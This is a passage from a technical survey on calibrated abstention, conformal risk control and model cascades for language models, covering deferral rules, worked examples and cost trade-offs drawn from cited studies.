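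Another method needs no correction. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, fixes 200 thresholds in advance, tests each at the full $\delta$ from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. The scan can return a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the strictest such threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

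### A worked method for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies upper bounds to question answering. Its method, CIC, samples ten answers per question and uses semantic entropy as the score. It labels each calibration answer right or wrong and computes a bound for every candidate threshold. Of the thresholds whose bound is at or below the target, it keeps the one that lets the model answer the most questions. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

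They tested seven older open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, randomly splitting each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows results with the exact binomial bound for six of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset.

| Model | Wrong without abstaining | 5% target: splits with no threshold | Wrong among answers | Coverage | 10% target: wrong among answers | Coverage |
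|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 0 | 4.4% | 66.1% | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18% | 0 | 4.3% | 65.5% | 9.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 0 | 4.3% | 57.2% | 9.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 34 | 4.0% | 17.6% | 9.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 0 | 4.1% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 86 | 5.5% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

The seventh model, Vicuna-7B, never reached the 5% target and reached the 10% target in only 34 splits. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, the Hoeffding bound gave no threshold in any split for six of the seven models, while the exact bound gave one in every split for four of them.

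In the 14 splits where the method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target, the model's error rate averaged 5.5%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often the method returns a threshold that misses the target and counts splits with no threshold as successes. When a model can barely meet a target, the few calibration sets that seem to meet it may mostly do so by chance.

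The experiments also depart from the proof, which requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides $\delta$ by the list's length. Dong and Shinnou instead used the full $\delta$, tried every score in the calibration set as a threshold, and continued after failures. They justify this with the fixed-order argument, which only works if the scan stops at the first failure. The results are good evidence that the method works on these two datasets, but the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran.

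### How much the system has to withhold

A system can't meet every target by choosing its threshold well. If a share $\mu$ of all its answers is wrong and the target is $\alpha$, then even with a perfect ranking it must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of its answers. Kotte recommends calculating this before any calibration. For a 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24% at finding names in text, a 10% target requires withholding at least 15.6% of answers. For a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%.

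At the 10% target in the table above, Qwen2.5-14B could have answered at most 92% of inputs and answered 86.5%, while Vicuna-13B could have answered at most 73% and answered 13.2%. The safety margin in the bound explains part of Vicuna's shortfall, since its error rate was only 7.1%, below the target. Most of the shortfall probably comes from a score that ranks its answers badly.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 20% or less. The Hoeffding bound certified a threshold in 51 of them, and the most powerful of the three tests did so in 80.

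### Conformal risk control

Upper bounds limit the chance that the chosen threshold is bad. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, guarantee only an average, which takes less data. They give each calibration example $i$ a loss $L_i(\tau)$ between 0 and 1 at threshold $\tau$. This loss must never increase as the threshold rises. They then choose the lowest threshold for which

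$$\frac{L_1(\tau) + \dots + L_n(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next input is then at most $\alpha$. The added 1 stands for the next input, whose loss could be as high as 1. If the average over all $n+1$ inputs is acceptable even with that loss, the threshold is at least as strict as the one the operator would choose after seeing every label. The new input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss can't exceed their average.

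The last step relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new input are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This is true if they are all independent draws from the same source. The binomial bound requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable, so 500 questions made by rewording 50 originals don't count as 500 independent examples.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used this method to decide when a Gemini Pro model should abstain. The model gave one answer and ten more samples, and the score was the number of samples the model itself judged to match the answer. The loss was 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, the rule allows 49 errors, while a 95% upper bound at a single threshold would allow only 38. The method kept errors within the target on TriviaQA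 and on Temporal Sequences, which has longer answers. On Temporal Sequences, it also abstained less often than log-probability thresholds did.

This loss counts errors as a share of all questions, as Chow did, not just the answered ones. If the system answers 400 of the 1,000 questions and gets 49 wrong, it meets the 5% target even though 12% of its answers are wrong.

### Controlling errors among the answers

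The selective risk can rise when the threshold does, as in the ten-input example from the first section. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that this prevents the standard theorem from applying directly.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the theory to such cases. For a target of 10%, each wrong answer adds 0.9 to a running total, each right answer subtracts 0.1, and withheld answers add nothing. The total is zero or less exactly when at most 10% of the answers are wrong. The guarantee then has an extra error term of

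$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one example is left out. With 1,000 examples, a 10% target and an average $K$ of 5, the term is 0.9 percentage points. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that it has to be divided by coverage, so for a system that answers 30% of questions it becomes 3 points.

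Wang and colleagues also construct an exact counterexample to an earlier method, LEC, which chose the loosest threshold that met a similar condition on the calibration data. Their alternative starts from a strict threshold certified as safe on separate data, then loosens it by a limited number of examples. It answered more questions than the strict threshold alone, but could add few when that threshold was only just safe.

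### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer with one false claim may still be useful once that claim is removed. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) have GPT-4 split an answer into claims, score each claim, delete those below a threshold, and merge the rest into a new text. The scoring method that worked best was to count how many of five other sampled answers contained the claim.

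The method first finds how strict the threshold would have to be to delete every false claim in each calibration answer. Suppose an answer has true claims scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and a false one scored 0.6. The threshold has to be just above 0.6, which also deletes the true claim at 0.4. With 50 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the method sorts the 50 required thresholds and takes the 41st lowest. A new answer's required threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions relative to those 50, so the chance that the chosen threshold leaves only true claims is at least 41/51, or 80.4%.

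Mohri and Hashimoto labelled by hand GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Deleting about half of the claims in biographies raised the share of answers without any false claim from about 25% to 80%. Deleting a quarter of the claims in answers to Google search questions raised that share by about 15 points, as did deleting a tenth of the claims in answers to maths problems. Across repeated random splits, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test half had only 25 answers.

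An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often led to empty or uninformative texts, even though the models had reference documents. They recommend also reporting how many texts keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question. Small models that check whether the reference supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

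The method judges each claim separately. This suits biographies better than proofs, where deleting one step can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates how the system samples its answers.

### Where the guarantee stops

All of these guarantees are averages over inputs like those in the calibration set. For example, the earlier invented system with groups A and B would meet a 6% target even though half of its answers to group B were wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops a version for groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group is simpler, but it requires a few hundred labelled answers per group. None of these methods can guarantee that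 a particular answer is right.

The guarantee also ends when the inputs change, or when a new prompt or model version changes the answers and their scores. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't fix this at any of the seven step sizes tested. A monitor given the correctness of every output certified none of the 16 cases, which was the right result, but few operators can check every output.

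Chen and colleagues saw the same problem with claim removal. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on claims from smaller models, the share of fully correct texts could fall below the target, especially on maths. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more texts with no claims at all.

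Finally, the guarantee covers only answers that the correctness judge marks wrong. Dong and Shinnou accepted a TriviaQA answer if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, and found error rates of 9% to 16% for three Qwen2.5 models. Kotte required an exact match and found an average error rate of 44% across five models, including the same three. Differences in prompts and question samples may explain some of this gap, but a 10% target means something different under each judge.

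An operator can allow for the judge's mistakes by checking a sample by hand. True errors can't exceed the errors the judge flags plus those it misses, so limiting the missed errors limits the total. On 100 hand-checked answers from Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found 45 mistakes by a judge based on word overlap. They replaced it with a language model and set its pass mark so that it made four mistakes, which limits the expected rate of missed errors to about 5% of questions. A measured error rate of 5% then guarantees only that the true rate is at most about 10%.

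## When deferring to a larger model is worth it

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every withheld answer. But when a system defers instead of abstaining, the larger model can also be wrong, so the benefit depends on how much better that model is on that input. A low confidence score only indicates that the smaller model will probably fail. If the larger model will probably fail too, the system runs a second model and gains little.

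### From face detectors to fallible experts

Rabanser and colleagues trace model cascades back to a face detector by Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. The detector examines a photograph through a small window at many positions and sizes, producing many windows, few of which contain a face. A first stage can make two brightness comparisons, for example between the eyes and the cheeks, in about 60 processor instructions. With a low enough threshold, it keeps all the faces and discards 60% of the other windows. The remaining windows go to slightly more complex classifiers. The full detector has 38 stages and more than 6,000 comparisons, but it used an average of 10 per window on a test set of 75 million windows.

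The stages' pass rates multiply. If each of ten stages passes 99% of the faces that reach it and 40% of the other windows, the whole cascade passes 90% of the faces and 0.01% of the other windows. The only decision the cascade can make early is "no face", and later stages can't recover a face that an earlier one discarded.

In the cascades discussed here, the smaller model can return any answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, studied learning to defer, where a system can pass a case to another decision-maker, a person or a model outside the designer's control. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is often wrong about tumours without pigment. If it defers based only on its own uncertainty, it passes these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer even though it is uncertain. The model may also need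 to defer when it is confident, because a doctor may have test results that the model never sees.

Madras and colleagues proved that rejection is a special case of deferral, in which the other decision-maker has the same loss on every input. If a doctor's decisions have an expected loss of 0.05 on every kind of case and each consultation adds 0.10, then deferring always has an expected loss of 0.15, the same as rejecting with a fixed penalty of 0.15.

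Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best decision when consulting the expert is free and all errors cost the same: defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. To learn this rule, they add "defer" to the classifier's list of labels and train it with the loss

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

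Here $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct label $y$, and $m$ is the expert's answer. When the expert is wrong, only the first term counts, as in ordinary training. When the expert is right, raising the probability of either the correct label or "defer" can lower the loss.

Suppose three labels have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 80% of the time on such inputs. The average loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities of the three labels and "defer" are proportional to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes them 0.33, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.44. "Defer" has the highest probability, so the system asks the expert. If the expert were right only half the time, the first label would have the highest probability.

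Training one network both to classify and to decide when to defer lets it concentrate on inputs that the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who knew some of the ten categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. They compared it with a system that trained two separate networks, one to classify and one to predict whether the expert would be right, and used whichever was more confident. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five categories, the single network reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate networks 62.3%. With the full training set, the single network's advantage, averaged across all the experts, was only about one percentage point.

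In another test, the expert imitated a typical human annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. The system trained for deferral reached 96.3%, while the one that compared separate confidence scores reached 95.1%, slightly less than the annotator alone.

Deferral can also increase unfairness. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system for detecting hateful or offensive tweets wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.23 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated fair expert, and 0.45 for the two combined by comparing confidence scores. Training the classifier for deferral did not significantly reduce this difference.

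Later research extended these loss functions. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses a weakness of the 2020 loss, which can miss a perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule even when the chosen model class contains one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) distinguishes training the classifier and deferral rule together from adding a deferral rule to a finished classifier. Operators of language-model cascades usually add the rule afterward because retraining large models is expensive.

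### The optimal deferral rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for deciding when a smaller trained model should defer to a larger one. For an input $x$, let $\eta_1(x)$ be the smaller model's chance of being right and $\eta_2(x)$ the larger model's. An error carries a penalty of 1, and a call to the larger model carries a penalty of $c$. The smaller model has already run in either case, so the compute it uses doesn't affect the comparison.

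Returning the smaller model's answer has an expected cost of $1 - \eta_1(x)$. Deferring has an expected cost of $1 - \eta_2(x) + c$. The system should therefore defer when

$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

As in Chow's rule, only the ratio of the costs matters. If an error costs 40 cents and a call to the larger model costs 2 cents, $c$ is 0.05. An operator with a fixed budget for calls can use the same rule, because under mild assumptions each deferral rate corresponds to some value of $c$.

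Classical rejection is equivalent to deferring to a larger model that is always right. In that case, $\eta_2(x)$ is 1 and the condition becomes $1 - \eta_1(x) > c$, which is Chow's rule.

Here are three invented inputs with a cost of 0.05:

| Input | Smaller model's chance of being right | Larger model's chance | Gain from deferring | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | yes |
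| B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 | no |
| C | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | yes |

Suppose the confidence score equals the smaller model's true chance of being right. As the threshold rises, the system defers B first, then A, then C. The optimal rule defers A first, then C, and leaves B to the smaller model.

If the operator can defer only one input, deferring A raises the expected accuracy on the three inputs from 61.7% to 75.0%. Deferring B raises it to only 62.3%, while deferring one at random raises it to 67.1% on average. Using a perfectly calibrated confidence score to choose which inputs to defer can therefore be worse than choosing at random.

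With no limit on deferrals, the optimal rule defers A and C and keeps B, for a total expected loss of 0.78, counting both errors and calls to the larger model. No confidence threshold can separate the inputs this way. The best threshold defers all three, for a total of 0.81.

The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the gain from deferring and $c$. Deferring B loses 0.03, while failing to defer A loses 0.35. A practical rule can therefore be wrong on many inputs like B without much harm, provided it defers the ones like A.

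The same reasoning works for more than two models. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert has a fee, and the best choice is the expert with the lowest expected sum of prediction loss and fee.

### When confidence alone is enough

The smaller model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if ranking inputs from least to most confident also ranks them from most to least gain from deferring. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that, in this case, deferring when the smaller model's chance of being right is below a threshold gives the same deferral curve as the optimal rule. Real confidence scores only estimate that chance, so they may still do worse than the optimal rule.

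The condition holds if the larger model is equally likely to be right on every input, even if that chance is only 80%. It also holds if the larger model halves the chance of error on every input, because the gain is then always half of the smaller model's chance of error. But it isn't enough for the larger model to be at least as good on every input, as it is on A, B and C, where using the confidence threshold still leads to bad choices.

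*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) expresses the same point as a formula for the cascade's error rate. Let $D$ be 1 when the system defers and 0 otherwise, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be 1 when the smaller or larger model is wrong. Then

$$\text{error} = \text{error of random deferral} + \text{Cov}(D, e_2) - \text{Cov}(D, e_1)$$

where the random deferral has the same deferral rate. The covariances measure how strongly deferral coincides with each model's mistakes. A good rule defers where the smaller model fails but the larger one doesn't. Deferring only B gives a covariance of 0.12 with the larger model's mistakes and 0.07 with the smaller model's, so the cascade does worse than random deferral by five percentage points.

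The paper reports that, in practice, the larger model's covariance is much smaller than the smaller model's. This explains why plain confidence thresholds often work well. Bouchard derives a similar identity that splits the advantage over random deferral into two AUROC terms.

### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

Jitkrittum and colleagues used image classifiers to build three situations in which the condition fails. In one, the larger model is a specialist. They trained a small network, MobileNet V2, on all the categories of ImageNet, and a larger one, EfficientNet B0, on all the images of ImageNet's 119 dog breeds but only some of the other images.

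Confidence thresholds were highly competitive when the larger network was trained on all the non-dog images as well as the dogs. They fell behind when it was trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, which made it a dog specialist. The thresholds deferred any image the small network was unsure about, including furniture and birds that the specialist was likely to get wrong. A rule that also considered the specialist's confidence deferred mostly dogs and was clearly more accurate, but it has to run the larger network on every image, so it only shows how much room there is for improvement.

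In the next experiment, the researchers gave random labels to the training images of 0, 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's categories, then trained a small network and a larger one on the result. Neither can learn a category whose training labels are random. The small network has low confidence on images from these categories, so a confidence threshold defers them, but the larger network's answers are no better. Input B in the table is a milder case of this. Deferral rules that took the larger network into account gave higher accuracy than the threshold over a wide range of deferral rates.

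In the last experiment, some categories were rare in training but common in testing. In the most uneven version, 25 categories of CIFAR-100 had 500 training images each and the other 75 had 50. The rare categories made up 23% of the training images but 75% of the test images. The larger network classified them more accurately, so images from these categories were worth deferring. The small network's confidence was a poor way to identify these images, presumably because a network trained mostly on common categories can misclassify a rare object as a common one with high confidence.

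Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) found in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* that corrupted images can also make a cascade fail when its confidence threshold is fixed at 0.7. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered their deferral score, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, from 0.69 to 0.35. The larger network was still useful, with 84% accuracy under mild noise compared with 67% for the smaller one, but the system often failed to defer to it when needed. Better deferral could have recovered about 19 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both networks' accuracy to below 10%, so no deferral rule could have helped much.

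Mitra and colleagues also tested the cascade on 30-frame sequences in which the image gradually got worse. On CIFAR-10, the deferral rate fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The cascade's answers also changed less often from frame to frame, so an operator who monitored only compute use and stability would have seen an improvement.

### Predicting the gain from the smaller model's output

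The optimal rule depends on the larger model's chance of being right, but a cascade saves no compute if it has to run the larger model to estimate that chance. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small third network to estimate the gain from deferring, using only the smaller model's output. The network takes all of the smaller model's softmax probabilities as input, which contain more information than the highest one alone. For example, if the smaller model splits its probability among several dog breeds, the image is probably a dog, even if no single breed has a high probability, so it is worth passing to a larger model that specializes in dogs.

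To create training data, both models run once on a set of labelled images. Suppose a picture shows a beagle. The smaller model gives 0.5 to "basset" and 0.3 to "beagle", and the larger model gives 0.9 to "beagle". The researchers tried three training targets:

| Rule | What the network learns to predict | Value for the beagle |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the smaller one is, otherwise 0 | 1 |
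| Diff-Prob | the larger model's probability for the correct label minus the smaller model's | 0.6 |
| MaxProb | the larger model's highest probability | 0.9 |

With Diff-01 and Diff-Prob, the system defers when the prediction exceeds $c$. With MaxProb, it first subtracts the smaller model's confidence from the prediction. For the beagle, this gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if the prediction is accurate.

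These rules beat confidence thresholds in all three experiments. With the dog specialist, they helped most at low deferral rates. With noisy labels, they learned not to defer images with extremely low confidence. Diff-01 best identified the rare categories that the larger network handled better. When both networks were trained on ordinary data, the learned rules added little or nothing.

A third network that predicts how well the larger model will do on an input can't improve much on a plain confidence threshold in two situations. The first is when the larger model's probabilities match the true posterior probabilities. Its confidence then depends only on how ambiguous the input is, which the smaller model's confidence already estimates, and the third network has no better information. The second is when the larger model's mistakes follow no pattern visible in the smaller model's output.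 The best prediction is then the same average for every input, so the rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

A learned rule can also overfit. When the dog specialist had 8% of the other images, it was right about some of them, so the gain was harder to predict. Diff-01 then did well on its training data but failed to generalise to new images, although its network had only two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. If the network can represent the true gain, the theoretical bound on the extra cost shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. An operator with little labelled data should therefore check on separate examples that a learned rule beats a plain threshold.

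The rule that Gupta and colleagues trained on quantiles of token probabilities applies the same idea to generated text.

### Training the smaller model for its place in a cascade

The smaller model doesn't have to learn inputs that the larger one will handle. Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024) apply this in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, which trains the smaller model and keeps the larger one fixed. Their loss skips every token that both models predict wrongly. Suppose a training answer gives a person's birthplace and year of birth. The smaller model still trains on the town if the larger model predicts it correctly, but if neither model predicts the year correctly, the loss skips that token so that the smaller model doesn't use capacity on it.

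They tested this with two of Google's PaLM 2 models. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the cascade's accuracy rose by two percentage points with the same amount of computation. All of the gain came from inputs that the smaller model kept. On one task, the smaller model had become more accurate overall, while on another its overall accuracy hardly changed, but it was right more often on the inputs it was confident about. For translation, the smaller model also improved on its own, perhaps because the skipped tokens included errors in the training data.

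Gatekeeper, the training method that Rabanser and colleagues propose, acts on confidence directly. It takes a finished small model and trains it further with

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{incorr}}$$

The first part is the usual training loss, applied only to examples the model gets right, which makes it more confident on them. The second part applies to examples it gets wrong and penalises any departure from equal probabilities for all labels. For a wrong answer with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this penalty is 0.46, and it falls to zero when all three are one third. This trains the model to give low confidence on these examples, so that the system defers them, but doesn't teach it the right answers.

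Low values of the weight $\alpha$ made it much easier to separate the smaller model's right answers from its wrong ones, but made the model less accurate overall. High values preserved its accuracy but improved deferral less. This trade-off appeared with image classifiers, Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, and models that answer questions about images. Instructing the Gemma model to be less confident when unsure, or to answer "N", did not reliably help.

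Rabanser and colleagues report that their method, Gatekeeper, improved deferral tenfold on ARC-Challenge. They measure deferral on the same 0-to-1 scale as Mitra and colleagues, so the untuned model can't have scored much above 0.1, and the improvement is so large partly because that starting score was very low. They also acknowledge that they mostly compared Gatekeeper with a single untuned model.

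A better deferral score doesn't guarantee a more accurate cascade. When Mitra and colleagues trained Gatekeeper on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.1$, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.86, but the cascade classified only 58% of images correctly. Before this training, the small network alone had classified 75% correctly. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the score was only 0.69, but the cascade's accuracy reached 92%, close to the larger network's 94%. The fixed threshold of 0.7 may have suited some versions of the network better than others. But the deferral score measures only how much of the possible improvement over random deferral a system achieves, so a network that makes many errors can still score well if it identifies them. An operator should choose $\alpha$ by the accuracy of the whole cascade at a deferral rate the operator can sustain.

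### Deferring token by token

A smaller model may have low confidence in a single name in a long, otherwise easy answer. A cascade that defers whole answers then discards the smaller model's text and regenerates the whole answer with the larger model. A token-level cascade instead applies the deferral rule at each token. If the smaller model's highest next-token probability is below the threshold, the larger model generates that token, and the smaller model continues from there.

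This is often slow because each call to the larger model produces only one token. Speculative decoding avoids the problem by having the smaller model draft a block of tokens, such as five, which the larger model checks all at once. If the smaller model gives a drafted token probability $q$ and the larger one gives it $p$, the system accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the larger model than under the smaller one, and starts a new draft from there.

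Suppose only two tokens are possible. The smaller model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the larger model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The draft contains the first token 80% of the time, and the system accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The system therefore outputs the first token 60% of the time and the second 40%. These match the larger model's probabilities, so the system produces text of the same quality in less time.

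*Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) combines speculative decoding with deferral. At each position, a deferral rule decides whether the output should follow the smaller or the larger model's probabilities. Where it chooses the smaller model, the system accepts the drafted token even if the larger model gives another token a higher probability. The rule can compare both models' confidence because the larger model has already processed the whole draft. An ordinary cascade would have to run the larger model on every input to do this, and it saves computation by avoiding that.

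Deferral also has a different cost here. It costs time only if the system rejects the drafted token, and the probability of this equals the distance between the two distributions:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \sum_v \max\{0,\; p(v) - q(v)\}$$

In the example, the distance is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is the share of drafts that the system rejects. The optimal rule is the one for ordinary cascades with $c$ replaced by $\alpha D_{\text{TV}}$, where $\alpha$ is now the price of a rejection. In practice, the system estimates each model's chance of being right by its highest token probability, and defers when

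$$\max_v q(v) < \max_v p(v) - \alpha D_{\text{TV}}$$

This comparison can accept a poor token, because the smaller model may by chance draw an unlikely one from a sharply peaked distribution. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore also test a rule for individual tokens. It keeps a drafted token if the larger model gives it at least $1 - \alpha$ times the probability of the larger model's most likely token. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a top probability of 0.5, the rule keeps any token to which the larger model gives a probability of at least 0.35.

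Each value is a method's speed relative to the larger model alone when matching its quality, so values below 1 mean the method was slower. The models were versions of Google's T5 with 77 million and 800 million parameters, and they sampled tokens from their full distributions.

| Method | Translation | Short news summaries (XSum) | Longer news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade that defers whole answers | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
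| Token-level cascade | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| Speculative decoding that tolerates some deviation | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| Speculative cascade, optimal rule | 1.95 | 1.17 | 1.80 |
| Speculative cascade, rule for individual tokens | 1.85 | 1.18 | 1.89 |

With Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters, the rule for individual tokens matched the larger model's quality with fewer rejections than the other methods on seven of eight benchmarks, and often exceeded that quality. The optimal rule was less effective with these models. The researchers suggest that the larger model's probabilities are a better guide to both models' tokens than a comparison of each model's highest token probability.

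Speculative cascades suit an operator who wants faster answers, but they don't save computation, because the larger model still processes every drafted token. An operator who pays for each token the larger model processes would save more with an ordinary cascade, which defers only some inputs. Ordinary cascades also had an advantage in the T5 tests when the time limit was very tight.

Other systems call the larger model only at selected tokens. In three of the methods that *TokenRouter* (2026) compares, the larger model writes one token and then returns control. In a fourth, R-Stitch, the larger model continues until its own uncertainty is low. *RelayGen* (2026) points out that frequent switching works poorly with speculative decoding, which is fastest when the smaller model drafts long blocks without interruption.

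## What cascades gain, and how many models they need

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per query and a large one costs 20. If the cascade defers a share $r$ of queries, the average cost is $1 + 20r$. Deferring 25% of queries costs 6 units per query, less than a third of what the large model costs alone. The cascade saves money only if $1 + 20r < 20$, so it must defer fewer than 95% of queries. In general, the limit is one minus the small model's cost divided by the large model's, so it drops to 80% if the small model costs a fifth as much as the large one.

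*Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) adds a third term, the cost of deciding whether to defer. For example, drawing four extra samples to measure agreement raises the fixed cost from 1 unit to 5. Deferring 25% of queries then costs 10 units, and the limit falls to 75%. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that savings also shrink when the small model often fails, because every deferral takes a full run of the large model. Even without the extra samples, the cascade in the example costs 13 units at a deferral rate of 60%.

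A cascade also makes some users wait longer than they would with the large model alone. If the small model takes one second and the large one five, a deferred query takes six. At a deferral rate of 25%, the average wait is 2.25 seconds, but a quarter of users wait six seconds instead of five.

These sums assume that deferred queries cost as much as any others. Bouchard tested this by correlating the cheaper model's confidence with the cost of the more expensive model's answer. Across 28 pairs of models, the median strength of the correlation was 0.06 on short factual questions and 0.33 on coding problems. An operator should therefore measure the cost of the queries the system defers.

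### FrugalGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built the best-known early cascade of commercial language models, *FrugalGPT*. In March 2023, they compared 12 models from five providers and found that reading ten million tokens cost $30 with GPT-4 and $0.20 with GPT-J, a small open model. Their system picks the three models and two confidence thresholds that give the highest accuracy on labelled examples within a set budget. To score confidence, they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, to predict whether an answer to a question is correct.

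In one of their tests, the system had to determine from financial headlines whether the price of gold was going up or down, was neutral, or wasn't mentioned. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the system selected a cascade that starts with GPT-J and accepts its answer if the score is above 0.96. Otherwise, the cascade tries J1-L, a model from AI21, and accepts its answer if the score is above 0.37. GPT-4 answers the rest. The second threshold is probably so much lower because rejecting J1-L's answer always means paying for GPT-4.

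This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because the models made different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheap model was right. Chen and colleagues also report savings of up to 98% when the cascade only has to match the best single model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that the 80% and 98% figures don't conflict because they describe different operating points.

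The 98% saving is the best result, and it depended on the very large price differences between models in 2023 and on labelled examples of the same task. All the cascades had three models to keep the search simple, so the experiment couldn't show whether the third model was worth having.

### Two models against one, and against more

Bouchard tested this in 2026 with eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, using May 2026 prices. The most expensive model cost 53 to 115 times as much per question as the cheapest, depending on the benchmark. Five of the nine deferral scores came directly from token probabilities. Two were trained to predict whether the current model was right, and the other two to predict how much the next model would improve on it.

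Bouchard made 50 random half-and-half splits of each benchmark's questions. In each split, Bouchard used one half to choose the models and thresholds, trying every combination at each of 500 budgets, and the other half only to measure accuracy. Bouchard repeated the search with limits of one, two, three, four and five models. The table gives the range over the nine scores, averaged over budgets and splits.

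| Benchmark | Accuracy of cheapest model | Accuracy of best model | Gain from allowing two models instead of one (points) | Change from allowing a third (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 55.4% | 84.3% | 2.3 to 3.9 | −0.95 to +0.27 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57.9% | 83.0% | 5.3 to 7.2 | −0.50 to +0.43 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 14.5% | 81.8% | 2.1 to 3.5 | −1.52 to −0.07 |
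| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 4.4% | 38.2% | 6.2 to 8.2 | −2.24 to −0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 17.9% | 70.0% | 4.7 to 7.3 | −0.21 to −0.01 |

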